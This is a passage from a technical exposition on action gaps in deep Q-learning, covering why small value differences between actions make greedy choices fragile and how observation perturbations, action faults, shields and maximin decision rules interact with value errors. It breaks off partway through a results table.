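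A network trained with a squared-error loss is unlikely to learn such small differences early. Suppose two actions are worth 15.02 and 14.98. An untrained network that outputs 0 for both has a mean squared error of about 225. Outputting 15 for both reduces the error to 0.0004, which removes more than 99.999% of the loss without distinguishing the better action. Each correction is proportional to the error, so early updates mostly raise both outputs together. By the time the difference between the actions becomes the main remaining error, it may be much smaller than the noise in the targets. If the targets are typically off by 0.5, the noise adds 0.25 to the squared error, over 600 times the 0.0004 that comes from ignoring the difference.

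The shared part also keeps changing as the agent improves. Suppose a table holds 15.02 for the greedy action and 14.98 for the second, and better play later in the game raises the true value of both by 0.5. The agent takes the greedy action often, so that estimate soon rises to 15.52. If it rarely tries the second action, that estimate stays at 14.98, and the learned gap grows from 0.04 to 0.54 although the true gap has not changed. In a deep network, an update for one action can also raise the estimates for the others, which reduces this lag but does not ensure that they all rise by the right amount.

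In their work on value-sharing, Nagarajan and colleagues made the related criticism that standard Q-learning updates each action's value separately, although the values in a state have much in common. Their mean-expansion layer and the dueling networks of Wang and colleagues both learn the shared part more efficiently.

A small gap between action values can be correct. In the racing game Enduro, steering left or right hardly matters when no car is nearby, so an accurate network should give both actions almost the same value. The Seaquest figure is an average over states and compares only the top two actions, so the best and worst actions could still differ greatly in value.

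Some evidence suggests that small learned gaps make the greedy action unstable. When Schaul and colleagues trained agents with advantage learning, which widens the learned gap by lowering the values of non-greedy actions, the greedy action changed much less often between updates. This shows that wider gaps can make the choice of action more stable, but not that they make the order of the actions more accurate.

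### More frequent decisions shrink the true gap

When an agent decides 50 times a second, each action lasts only a fiftieth of a second. One action then has little effect on the total reward, so its true value must be close to the value of the state. Leemon Baird identified this problem in the early 1990s, and Tallec, Blier and Ollivier gave a general proof in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (2019).

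Let δt be the time between decisions, and let F(s,a) be the rate at which action *a* changes the state. After one decision, the state has changed by about F(s,a)δt. Tallec and colleagues treat the reward as a rate too, so the action earns r(s,a)δt. To a first approximation, the difference between two actions' values is then

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b) \approx \delta t\,\big[\,r(s,a)-r(s,b)+\nabla V(s)\cdot\big(F(s,a)-F(s,b)\big)\big]$$

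∇V(s) is the slope of the state value, or how fast it changes with the state. Nothing in the brackets changes as δt shrinks, so halving δt halves the difference between the actions. V(s) barely changes if the discount factor is adjusted to keep the same time horizon in seconds.

For example, suppose a robot gains 1 unit of state value for every meter it moves closer to its goal, and can drive towards or away from the goal at 2 meters per second. With 10 decisions a second, the two actions lead to positions 0.4 meters apart, so their true values differ by 0.4. With 50 decisions a second, they differ by 0.08. A single wrong decision then loses less value, but a network that consistently ranks the actions wrongly drives the robot away from its goal just as fast at either rate.

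If the network's errors do not shrink along with the interval between actions, they eventually determine how it ranks the actions. Tallec and colleagues also proved that ordinary random exploration loses its effect, because very brief random actions average out and the agent follows an almost predictable path. Shorter intervals therefore make the action values harder to distinguish and give the agent less varied experience to learn them from.

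Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and agents usually make one decision every four frames, or 15 a second. This rate probably contributes to the small gap in Seaquest, although Wang and colleagues did not measure its effect separately.

*Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game* (Harmon, Baird and Klopf, 1994) supports the theory with experiments on a simulated contest between two continuously moving players. Q-learning failed to converge as the time step became small. Baird's alternative, advantage updating, converged at every step size. It learns the advantage divided by the time step, and this ratio does not shrink towards zero as the step does.

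Tallec and colleagues combined this idea with deep networks and compared it with DDPG, a relative of deep Q-learning for continuous actions. At shorter intervals, DDPG's scores fell on the simulated Ant and HalfCheetah robots and became more variable on a pendulum task. The new method was fairly stable on the pendulum and Ant but not clearly so on HalfCheetah. These tests show the practical effect on scores, but they did not directly measure how the networks ranked actions.

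The proof assumes that the state value changes smoothly, but in some important states it does not. A pendulum may have just enough momentum to reach the top, or may first need to swing back to gain more. At the boundary between these cases, the state value jumps, so even a brief action can make a large difference. The gap therefore need not shrink in the states where a mistake does the most harm.

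Agents that estimate the whole probability distribution of the return following each action, rather than only its average, face the same problem. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) proves that these distributions also become indistinguishable as the interval between decisions shrinks. For a broad class of problems, the distance between them shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the interval, and in some it shrinks no faster. In those problems, making decisions 100 times as often would reduce the differences between average returns by a factor of about 100, but those between distributions by a factor of only about 10. An agent that ranks actions by their average return would still have to rely on the smaller differences between averages.

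### An update for one action moves the others

All the outputs of a deep Q-network share the same hidden layers. The last hidden layer represents the game screen as a list of numbers, called features, and each action's value is a weighted sum of these features.

Suppose there are two features, with values of 5 and 0.2. Action A has weights of 3 and 0.1, and action B has weights of 3 and −0.1. A's value is 3 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 15.02, and B's is 14.98. The first feature carries the shared part of the value, and the second carries the difference. Now suppose the agent takes A and the target is 1 higher than A's estimate. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 affects the values in two ways:

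- **Through A's weights.** Each weight changes in proportion to its feature, which raises A's value by 0.25 and leaves B's unchanged.
- **Through the features.** The earlier layers change so that the features themselves shift. If the step could adjust the features directly, they would rise by 0.03 and 0.001, which raises both values by about 0.09.

B's estimate therefore rises by more than twice the original gap, although the agent did not try B. This is useful if the target was high because the whole state is better than the network had estimated, since B's estimate should then rise too. If the target was high because of something specific to A, the update makes B's estimate worse.

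The same step also affects other states. In a state with features of 5 and −0.2, B is the better action by 0.04. The change to A's weights alone raises A's value there by 0.25, which makes A the greedy action. So a single noisy target can reverse a correct ranking in a state outside the training batch.

When Schaul and colleagues froze the hidden layers of a trained agent and continued training only the final linear layer, the greedy action changed far less often. Neither holding the training data fixed nor replacing the bootstrapped targets with actual returns had this effect. Changes to the shared features therefore seem to cause much of the instability, even when the targets contain no bootstrapping error.

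In an extreme case, the learned values hardly depend on the action. In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate Android phones by tapping and typing. Their value function is a small network that uses a much larger pretrained model's features of the screen and a proposed action to estimate how likely the action is to lead to success. If those features contain little information about what actions do, the small network can remove most of its error by learning how promising the screen is and ignoring the action.

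In examples from one version of their system, Bai and colleagues found that different actions in the same state received nearly the same value. That version used features from two older models, BLIP-2 for images and BERT for text. A version with features from an unmodified vision-language model, which processes images and text together, distinguished some actions but missed finer differences, such as where on the screen to tap. To address this, they first trained the vision-language model to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen.

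| Features used by the value function | Success rate on web shopping tasks |
|---|---|
| Unmodified vision-language model | 31.9% |
| BLIP-2 and BERT | 47.6% |
| Vision-language model trained to predict screen changes | 58.0% |

The policy that collected the training data succeeded 25% of the time. The improvement from 31.9% to 58.0% suggests that features with information about actions matter a lot. But the version that nearly ignored the action in the examples outperformed the unmodified vision-language model, so sensitivity to the action does not fully explain the scores. The account is also inconsistent, because Bai and colleagues say elsewhere in the same work that the unmodified model was the one that nearly ignored the action.

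Digi-Q learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts, so the shortage of data on alternative actions probably also contributed. A deep Q-network for Atari is less prone to this failure because it has a separate output for every action and adjusts its features during training. But it can still give all the actions in a state nearly the same value if its features mainly describe how well the game is going.

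## When a value error changes the decision, and what the change costs

An error in an action's estimated value reduces the agent's reward only if it changes which action the agent takes. The average loss in a state is therefore the probability of a change multiplied by how much worse the new action truly is. An agent can change its action often and lose almost nothing if the new actions are nearly as good, but a few switches to a bad action can ruin an episode.

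### Errors below half the true gap

Suppose the best action in a state is worth 10, the second best is worth 9, and no estimate is wrong by more than *e*. The estimate for the best action is then at least 10 − *e*, and every other estimate is at most 9 + *e*, so the best action still has the highest estimate as long as *e* is below 0.5. In general, the action with the highest estimate is the best one if every value error in the state is smaller than half the true gap between the best and second-best actions. Farahmand built his 2011 analysis on this condition and pointed out that once the errors are this small, reducing them further in that state doesn't improve the decision.

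With larger errors the agent may choose wrongly, but it loses at most 2e in value, because it can rank another action above the best one only if their true values are within 2e of each other. When the true gap is tiny, the agent is easily mistaken but loses little. In a conference slide on this case, Farahmand describes choosing the wrong action as "not a big deal".

The bound *e* has to cover every action, including those with the least data. Even if the greedy action's value is accurate, a large overestimate of the worst action can give that worst action the highest estimated value.

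A network can break the half-gap condition and still choose the best action. Network Y, from the earlier example with true values of 10, 9.8 and 2, does so with errors of up to 7.6 in a state where the true gap is 0.2. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) makes the general point that a greedy policy only compares values, so getting the comparisons right matters more than getting the numbers right.

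### How often noise reverses two actions

The half-gap condition deals with the largest possible error. If errors are random, it is more useful to know how often they reverse the order of two actions. Suppose the errors for the best and second-best actions are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The difference between them has standard deviation σ√2, so the probability that the second action gets the higher estimate is

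$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\text{true gap}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the true gap is 0.04, equal to the average learned gap in Seaquest, the probability of ranking the worse action higher is about 24% at σ = 0.04 and 43% at σ = 0.15. The larger σ is 1% of an action value of 15, so a network can predict returns very well and still choose between its top two actions little better than chance.

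In the next table, σ stays at 0.15 and the true gap varies. The last column shows the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the value lost.

| True gap | Probability of choosing the second action | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 43% | 0.017 |
| 0.15 | 24% | 0.036 |
| 0.30 | 8% | 0.024 |
| 0.60 | 0.2% | 0.001 |

The average loss is greatest when the true gap is about as large as σ, and with two actions it is at most about a quarter of σ. With more actions, the errors are more likely to rank a wrong action first.

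Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same model of noisy values in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, but without assuming a normal distribution. They note that a wrong choice during training also changes the experience the agent collects, which slows learning. Their remedy includes averaging several networks. Averaging 16 networks with independent errors would cut σ from 0.15 to 0.0375, and the probability of a reversal at a true gap of 0.04 from 43% to 23%. On four Atari games, their agents generally did better as the number of networks rose from 2 to 16. This fits the model, but the networks also help form one another's training targets, so the improvement may not be due only to less noise in the choice of action.

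The errors are probably not independent in a deep Q-network, because its outputs share most of their layers. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them is much smaller, and the 43% falls to 28%. At a correlation of 0.99, it falls to 3%. Predicting how often an agent chooses wrongly therefore requires measuring the errors in the differences between action values, which the usual comparison of predicted and achieved returns does not measure.

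### How far an observation can move before the action changes

Perturbing the observation can change the action even when the network's values for the original observation are exact. The size of the perturbation needed depends on the learned gap and on how steeply the network's outputs respond to its input. The Lipschitz constant L bounds this steepness, so changing the observation by a distance δ changes no action value by more than Lδ. For Atari, δ can be the largest change to any pixel, with pixels scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

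In the worst case, the highest value falls by Lδ while the runner-up rises by Lδ, which narrows the learned gap by 2Lδ. The greedy action therefore cannot change while

$$\delta < \frac{\text{learned gap}}{2L}$$

The right-hand side is the safe radius. With a learned gap of 0.04, the radius is 0.01 at L = 2 and 0.001 at L = 20. A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on a 256-level gray scale.

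Perturbations this small can sharply lower an agent's score. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents trained with three methods, including deep Q-networks, on four Atari games. Their attack shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction most weakens the network's preference for its chosen action. In many cases, ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more, and the deep Q-networks were more vulnerable than the other agents. If such a perturbation reverses a learned gap of 0.04, L must be at least 20.

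The factor of 2 depends on how one measures distance. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gives the general rule for image classifiers, where the factor is 2 if distance is the largest change in any coordinate and √2 if it is Euclidean.

L is harder to find than the learned gap. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) bounds L by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If each of five layers can triple a distance, the bound is 243, but the true L is usually much lower because the change that one layer stretches most is seldom the change that the next layer stretches most. A loose bound makes the calculated radius too small, so the greedy action may stay the same under perturbations much larger than that radius.

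Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* by building a network whose L cannot exceed 1. The network's safe radius is therefore at least half the difference between its top two outputs, a bound that can be calculated directly from those outputs.

*CROP* (2021) limits the steepness of an existing network by averaging each action value over many copies of the observation with random noise added. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1, and let ν be the standard deviation of the noise. The safe radius, in Euclidean distance, is

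$$\frac{\nu}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) proves the same kind of guarantee for a deep Q-network trained for use with such noise. A narrow learned gap still gives a very small radius. If values can range from 0 to 30 and the top two averages are 15.02 and 14.98, the radius is 0.0017ν.

The safe radius guarantees that the action stays the same, which is useful only if the original action was good. Guaranteeing a good action also requires a bound on the value errors. If every estimate at the true observation is within *e* of the true value, then every estimate at the altered observation is within e + Lδ of it. The agent still picks the best action if this sum is below half the true gap, and otherwise it loses at most 2(e + Lδ) on that decision. With e = 0.1, L = 20 and a true gap of 1, the agent can tolerate any δ below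 0.02.

### A wide learned gap may itself be an error

Networks X and Y have learned gaps of 0.3 and 0.4. If both have L = 20, the safe radius is 0.0075 for X and 0.01 for Y. Undervaluing B widens Y's gap and so makes Y look more robust, but just beyond its radius, Y may switch to its second-ranked action, C, and lose 8. Just beyond its own radius, X may switch to B and lose only 0.2.

If no value estimate is wrong by more than *e*, the learned gap and the true gap differ by at most 2*e*. X's errors do not exceed 0.1, so its learned gap of 0.3 implies a true gap between 0.1 and 0.5. Y's errors reach 7.6, so with a learned gap of 0.4, its true gap could be anywhere from 0 to 15.6. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) uses this inequality to turn an assumption about true gaps into a bound on learned ones. This first requires a limit on the value errors, which cannot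 be determined from the learned gap.

A learned gap can widen without becoming more accurate. In the earlier example of a stale estimate, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.54 because the agent had updated only the greedy action's value. Some training methods, such as advantage learning, widen the gap deliberately. Robust training may also widen it, whatever the true values are, because a larger learned gap makes it easier to keep the greedy action the same under small perturbations.

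Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary agent, then train a new network to copy its actions, with a penalty when the copied action's output leads the runner-up's by less than a chosen threshold. The new network's outputs therefore do not estimate reward, and a lead of 1 does not measure how much reward the agent would lose by taking the second-ranked action.

In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) enlarge the safe radius during training. They warn that doing this directly to a Q-network can distort its values and cause overestimation, so they train a separate reference network in the ordinary way and train the robust network to imitate its choices. This helps the robust network rank the right action highest, to the extent that the reference network is right, but does not ensure that the robust network's values for the other actions are accurate.

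The true gap also depends on the rewards the designer chooses. For one task, *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for every step, and a combination of the two. At a discount factor of 0.95, the true gaps are about 0.0024, 0.0485 and 0.0509. A value error of 0.01 would be harmless under the last two designs but could change the action under the first. A gap should therefore be compared with errors measured under the same rewards.

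### The cost of changed actions over an episode

Let V\*(s) be the value of the best action in state *s*. If the agent takes action *b* once and then acts optimally, it loses V\*(s) − Q\*(s,b). If it deviates again later, it also loses whatever those later deviations cost. Writing F(s) for the total expected loss from state *s*,

$$F(s)=\big[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,b)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s')\big]$$

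The same equation applies to F(s′), to the state after that, and so on. Substituting repeatedly gives the performance difference formula, which Farahmand also derives in his proof:

$$F(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The total loss is the discounted sum of the one-step losses, each calculated from the true values. Steps where the agent takes the best action add nothing to the sum.

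Suppose a single state repeats forever and offers three actions with immediate rewards of 1, 0.8 and −7. With γ = 0.9, their true values are 10, 9.8 and 2. Now suppose a disturbance changes the agent's action in 10% of steps.

| Replacement | Cost of one change | Average cost per step | Total discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, worth 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| C, worth 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |

Dividing the average cost per step by 1 − γ gives the total loss. Calculating from the rewards gives the same result. With C as the replacement, the average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−7) = 0.2 per step, so the total is 2 instead of 10, a loss of 8. The disturbance changes the action equally often in both cases, but the loss with C is 40 times the other. The total loss equals the cost of one change here because the discounted number of steps is 10 and one step in ten has a change. With a discount factor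 of 0.99 and the same costs per change, the losses would be 2 and 80.

The formula also applies when the agent deviates repeatedly. In the earlier cake example, the loss is 0.1 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …), or about 0.18, where 0.45 is γ times the 50% chance that the agent can eat again.

Most trained agents are not optimal, so a tester usually wants to know how far a disturbance lowers the agent's own return. The formula still works if the values of the agent's undisturbed policy replace V\* and Q\*. Some terms can then be negative, because a forced action may be better than the one the agent would have chosen.

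The sum covers the states that the disturbed agent visits. This makes no difference when one state repeats, but it can matter a great deal otherwise. A wrong turn of the wheel does much more harm at the edge of the road than in the middle, and earlier mistakes may have brought the car to the edge. An estimate based only on states from undisturbed play can therefore be much too low.

### Why large true gaps make value errors less harmful

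Farahmand wanted to explain why agents often act almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. He considered problems with two actions and assumed that small true gaps are rare. Specifically, he assumed that the proportion of states with a true gap between 0 and *t* is at most c·t^ζ, for some constants *c* and ζ. A larger ζ allows fewer states with very small gaps.

If the largest value error is *e*, the agent can choose wrongly only in states where the true gap is at most 2e, and each wrong choice costs at most 2e. The average loss per decision is therefore at most 2e × c(2e)^ζ. Adding up the losses over time gives

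$$\text{loss} \le C\,c\,(2e)^{1+\zeta}$$

The coefficient C accounts for discounting and for how much more often the agent visits some states than an optimal agent would. Halving the error halves the bound when ζ = 0 and quarters the bound when ζ = 1. In Farahmand's 500-state random walk, the loss was roughly proportional to the error raised to the power 1.85, so if the error fell tenfold, the loss would fall about seventyfold.

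Farahmand measures how common small gaps are only in the states an optimal agent visits. If a disturbance takes the agent to states that an optimal agent never reaches, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound also depends on *e*, the largest error over all states and actions. Farahmand proves a version for average errors too, but the benefit is smaller. With ζ = 1 and root-mean-square errors, the exponent falls from 2 to 4/3.

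With only two actions, a wrong choice loses exactly the true gap between their values. If there are more, it can lose more than the gap, which measures only how far the second-best action is from the best. The loss is still at most 2*e*, but only if *e* includes the errors in the values of all the actions.

Later work extends the analysis to more actions. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the loss shrinks exponentially as data accumulate if the true gap is above some fixed size in every state where the actions differ in value. Kolomeytsev obtains a bound like Farahmand's for agents that score actions with a learned state value and a model of the environment, and uses a one-step problem to show that the exponent cannot be improved. In another of his examples, a persistent error in the modeled rewards causes a loss of nearly 2γ times the error,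 however long training continues. Large gaps therefore help when they occur in most of the states that matter, but an error in the wrong place can still cause almost as much loss as the general bound allows.

Other 2026 theories of Q-learning assume that the smallest true gap in any state is above zero. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) uses this assumption to bound one error term in its analysis by 4/Δ times the square of the largest value error, where Δ is the smallest gap. With Δ = 0.04, that is 100 times the squared error. This improves on the ordinary bound of twice the error only when the error is below 0.02, which is half the gap, so the half-gap condition already guarantees the right action. *Sharp Gaussian Approximation for Q-Learning* (2026) proves that a condition of this kind requires a unique best action in every state.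 Many games probably don't meet this requirement, and Enduro may not meet it on an empty road.

When actions are continuous, such as the torque of a motor, the gap disappears because some other action is always almost as good as the best. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn instead measure how fast the true value falls away from its peak. They also consider how smoothly the value error varies between neighboring actions, because an error that similar actions share hardly moves the peak. If the peak is shaped like a parabola, the error varies smoothly, and states with flatter peaks are rare enough, the loss can shrink in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* samples, even though the value errors shrink only as 1/√*n*. This advantage disappears if the error changes abruptly from one action to the next.

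But large gaps do not determine how well an agent will learn. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examined why agents often learn badly with low discount factors, which shrink the true gaps. Neither the absolute size of the gaps nor their size relative to the action values explained the results. In one test, extra rewards raised every action value by 100, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values. The paper proposes instead that agents learn badly because gap sizes vary too much between states. A network fitting both very large and very small gaps can easily make errors that are negligible for the large ones but reverse the small ones.

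### When a fault changes the action

An action perturbation changes the chosen action with a probability that does not depend on the network's learned values. If a motor fails in 10% of steps, a wide learned gap between action values does not make it fail less often. The remaining factor is the loss in performance from each change, which depends on which action replaces the intended one.

Sometimes the agent chooses the replacement itself. If A is unavailable, network X chooses B and network Y chooses C. Over many one-step faults, the losses are those in the table above, 0.2 for X and 8 for Y at a fault rate of 10%. The difference between the two agents then comes entirely from how they rank the non-greedy actions.

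In other cases the fault chooses. If it picks B or C at random, either agent loses 4.1 on average over the repeating state. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) considers the worst case, in which an adversary takes control with a fixed probability and executes the most harmful action. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give failed actuators and patients who forget their medication as examples of actions that go wrong between the decision and its execution. With a fault probability of ρ, their equation for the value of a state is

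$$V(s)=(1-\rho)\max_a Q(s,a)+\rho\min_b Q(s,b)$$

The action values here already allow for later faults. The equation uses the lowest action value directly in planning, which ordinary Q-learning does not. Suppose a robot can take a path along a cliff, where its best action is worth 10 and its worst −50, or a detour, where they are worth 9 and 7. At ρ = 0.1, the cliff path is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 and the detour 8.8. If the robot wrongly estimates the worst action on the cliff path at 0, that path appears to be worth 9, and the robot takes it because of an error in the value of an action it would never choose.

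Liu and colleagues' algorithm simulates the faults during training by making the agent execute, with probability ρ, the action that currently looks most harmful. The agent therefore collects data on the actions that an ordinary agent neglects. In their experiments, on problems small enough to store all the values in a table, agents trained this way earned much more reward under action perturbations than agents trained without the simulated faults.

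## Decision rules that use the values of every action

An ordinary deep Q-network agent ignores its lower-ranked action values when it acts. Other controllers use them, either in every decision or only when the greedy action is unavailable, so they depend on the values that standard training leaves least accurate.

### Falling back to the next-ranked action

The simplest rule is to take the highest-ranked action that is still available. A broken motor or a shield (a safety filter that blocks dangerous actions) may rule out the agent's first choice. In one design from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the agent gives the shield a ranking of its actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If every ranked action is unsafe, the shield picks a safe action from outside the ranking. Without a ranking, the shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary but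 fixed safe one.

The ranking therefore affects how much reward the agent keeps after an intervention, but not whether the executed action is safe. If the shield blocks action A in the earlier example, the agent with network X loses far less reward than the agent with network Y, which ranks the two alternatives in the wrong order. The more actions a shield blocks, the lower the agent's executed action ranks, and the less data the agent is likely to have on it.

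A shield can also operate during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that computes the risk of every action in every state from a model of the environment, then tells the agent at each step which actions it may take. The agent never tries the blocked actions, but it practices the alternatives. If the shield is added only after training, the agent may have little experience of those alternatives.

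In *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) studied problems where the available actions vary at random. They showed that Q-learning is sound when it learns from sampled sets of actions. The maximum in the target then covers only the actions available in the next state, so the target uses the value of a lower-ranked action whenever the better ones are unavailable.

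This kind of practice can repair a bad ranking. Network Y estimates B at 2.5 and C at 9.6, but their true values are 9.8 and 2. Suppose A is missing on 10% of visits, and each try reveals an action's true value. At a learning rate of 0.1, C's estimate falls below 2.5 after 26 tries, or about 260 visits. The agent then switches to B and learns how good it is. In the earlier example with 18 actions and few random choices, correcting a similar mistake took about 23,000 visits.

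### The maximin rule

Falling back works if the agent knows what state it is in. When something may have altered the observation, several true states are possible, and the best action may differ between them. The maximin rule finds each action's lowest value over all the possible states, then takes the action for which this lowest value is highest:

$$\pi(\tilde{s})=\arg\max_a\ \min_{s\in B_\varepsilon(\tilde{s})} Q(s,a)$$

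Here s̃ is the observation, and B_ε(s̃) is the set of states within the perturbation radius ε of it.

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle that may be slightly to the left or right of its path. The true action values are as follows.

| Action | Obstacle on the left | Obstacle on the right | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer right | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| Steer left | −20 | 10 | −20 |
| Brake | 6 | 6 | 6 |

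If the camera shows the obstacle on the left, a greedy agent steers right. That is the best choice if the image is correct, but if the obstacle is really on the right, the agent gets −20 instead of 10. An agent that follows the maximin rule brakes and loses 4 in either case.

Braking is not the greedy action in either state, so an agent with standard training would rarely have tried it. It would also rarely have tried the lowest-ranked actions, whose values of −20 rule out steering.

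One wrong value can change which action the maximin rule selects. Suppose the network estimates that steering right is worth 7 when the obstacle is on the right. The lowest value for steering right is then 7, so the rule selects it over braking, and the vehicle may hit the obstacle. The greedy action is still correct in both states, so the undisturbed score would not reveal the error. An underestimate can be just as harmful. If the network valued braking at −25 in either state, the rule would reject the only safe action.

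If no estimate is wrong by more than *e*, each action's lowest value is also wrong by at most *e*. The maximin rule therefore makes the right choice if *e* is less than half the difference between the two highest entries in the last column. That limit is 13 in this example, compared with 2 for a greedy choice in either state. The maximin rule can therefore be correct with larger errors here, but the bound has to hold for every action in every possible state, including those with the least data.

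Random errors also bias the rule towards caution, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. If an action has the same true value in nine possible states, and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the lowest estimate is too low by 0.8 on average. The bias is larger for actions with noisier estimates, so the rule may avoid a safe action only because the agent has rarely tried it.

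### Comparing guaranteed lower bounds

Finding a neural network's exact minimum output over all possible inputs is too slow for real-time control. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on each action's estimated value and take the action with the highest bound.

The calculation starts with the range of each input and works through the network layer by layer. Each hidden unit outputs its input *z* if *z* is positive, and 0 otherwise. If the possible range of *z* includes both positive and negative numbers, the method encloses the output between two parallel lines. For a range from −1 to 3, the lines are 0.75*z* and 0.75(*z* + 1). At *z* = −1, the lower line gives −0.75, although the unit outputs 0. Such gaps can build up over the layers, but using lines makes the final bound a linear function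 of the observation, so a single formula gives its minimum. The perturbation radius can differ between inputs, which is useful when, for example, a robot's goal is known exactly but the position of an obstacle is not.

The slack can also change the decision. If the exact minimums for two actions are 6 and 5, but the bounds are 3 and 4, the method picks the worse action. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), an extended version of this work, proves that the method makes the same choice as the exact maximin rule if the bounds put the actions in the same order as the exact minimums.

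Everett and colleagues also bound how much the agent can lose by not knowing the true state. The loss is at most the highest upper bound on any action's value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's value. In the car example with exact bounds, this is 10 − 6 = 4. The guarantee applies to the learned values, which they assume are optimal. If the estimates can be wrong by up to *e*, the loss in true value may be as high as 4 + 2*e*.

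Lütjens and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The robot moved at 1 meter per second and had 11 possible changes of heading. Disturbances altered the other agent's apparent position. As the assumed perturbation radius grew to about 0.1, the robot had fewer collisions and earned more reward. Beyond that, the reward dropped sharply because the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached the goal.

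Lütjens and colleagues think inaccurate values were the likely cause, because a larger radius includes states far from the training data. They note that a robot with perfect values could also run away or stop if every action might lead to a collision. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, noise reduced the ordinary agent's score from 199 to 141. The certified rule raised the score under noise to 180.

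The attack in these tests tries to make the agent take the action with the lowest learned value in the true state. If the network ranks its worst actions incorrectly, the attack may target an action that does little harm. Errors in the values of low-ranked actions can therefore also make an agent look more robust than it is.

### Using past observations to rule out states

The maximin rule becomes less cautious when fewer states are possible. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024), the agent keeps a belief M, the set of states it could be in given what it has seen and done. After each action, the agent works out which states it could have reached from those in M and discards any that are too far from the new observation. If the car's earlier images had ruled out an obstacle on the right, the agent could safely steer right.

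Sun and Zheng also put the maximin rule into the training target:

$$r+\gamma\max_b\min_{m\in M}Q(m,b)$$

An ordinary Q-learning target uses only the highest action value in the next state. A target that compares every action's lowest value over the possible next states can also use the values of non-greedy actions, so errors in those values can spread to earlier states.

The learned values may never settle, because repeating this update does not always bring different sets of estimates closer together. Assuming that rewards and transitions vary smoothly, Sun and Zheng prove a bound on how far the action values can fall below Q\*. The bound is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² times a term that grows with the perturbation radius. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 19,900, so the experiments are more informative than the bound.

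Computing exact beliefs is impractical in large problems. On a grid with continuous positions, Sun and Zheng used a recurrent network to predict possible states from past observations and actions. For Atari, they used a diffusion model, which removes noise from images, to generate possible clean versions of the screen. The table gives average scores under attack for the maximin rule and the belief, separately and together.

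| Method | Continuous grid, ε = 0.5 | Pong, ε = 15/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin rule without a belief | −71 | −21 |
| Standard network with a predicted or cleaned state | 45.7 | 18.8 |
| Maximin rule with a belief | 176 | 19.3 |

On the grid, the combination did much better than either part alone. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, cleaning the image provided nearly all the protection. The remaining difference of 0.5 points is small compared with the variation between the ten test episodes.

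### Is the protection in the values or in the rule?

Sun and Zheng changed both the training target and the way the agent chose actions after training, so their main results cannot show which change made the agent robust. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng later separated the two changes in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. They trained a second agent that collected data under attack with the maximin rule but learned from the ordinary target. Then they tested each agent's learned values with both the greedy and the maximin rule.

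Their main experiment used a 5-by-5 grid and 500 random seeds. The agent received 10 for reaching gold, −10 for hitting a bomb and −1 for any other step, with a limit of 1,000 steps. An attacker could report a neighboring cell instead of the true one. The worst case for each seed was the agent's lowest score across undisturbed play and play against each of 21 trained attackers.

| How the agent learned its values | Rule in the test | Undisturbed mean | Undisturbed median | Worst-case mean |
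|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Greedy | 7.35 | 7.38 | −969 |
| Attacked data, ordinary target | Greedy | 7.45 | 7.44 | −950 |
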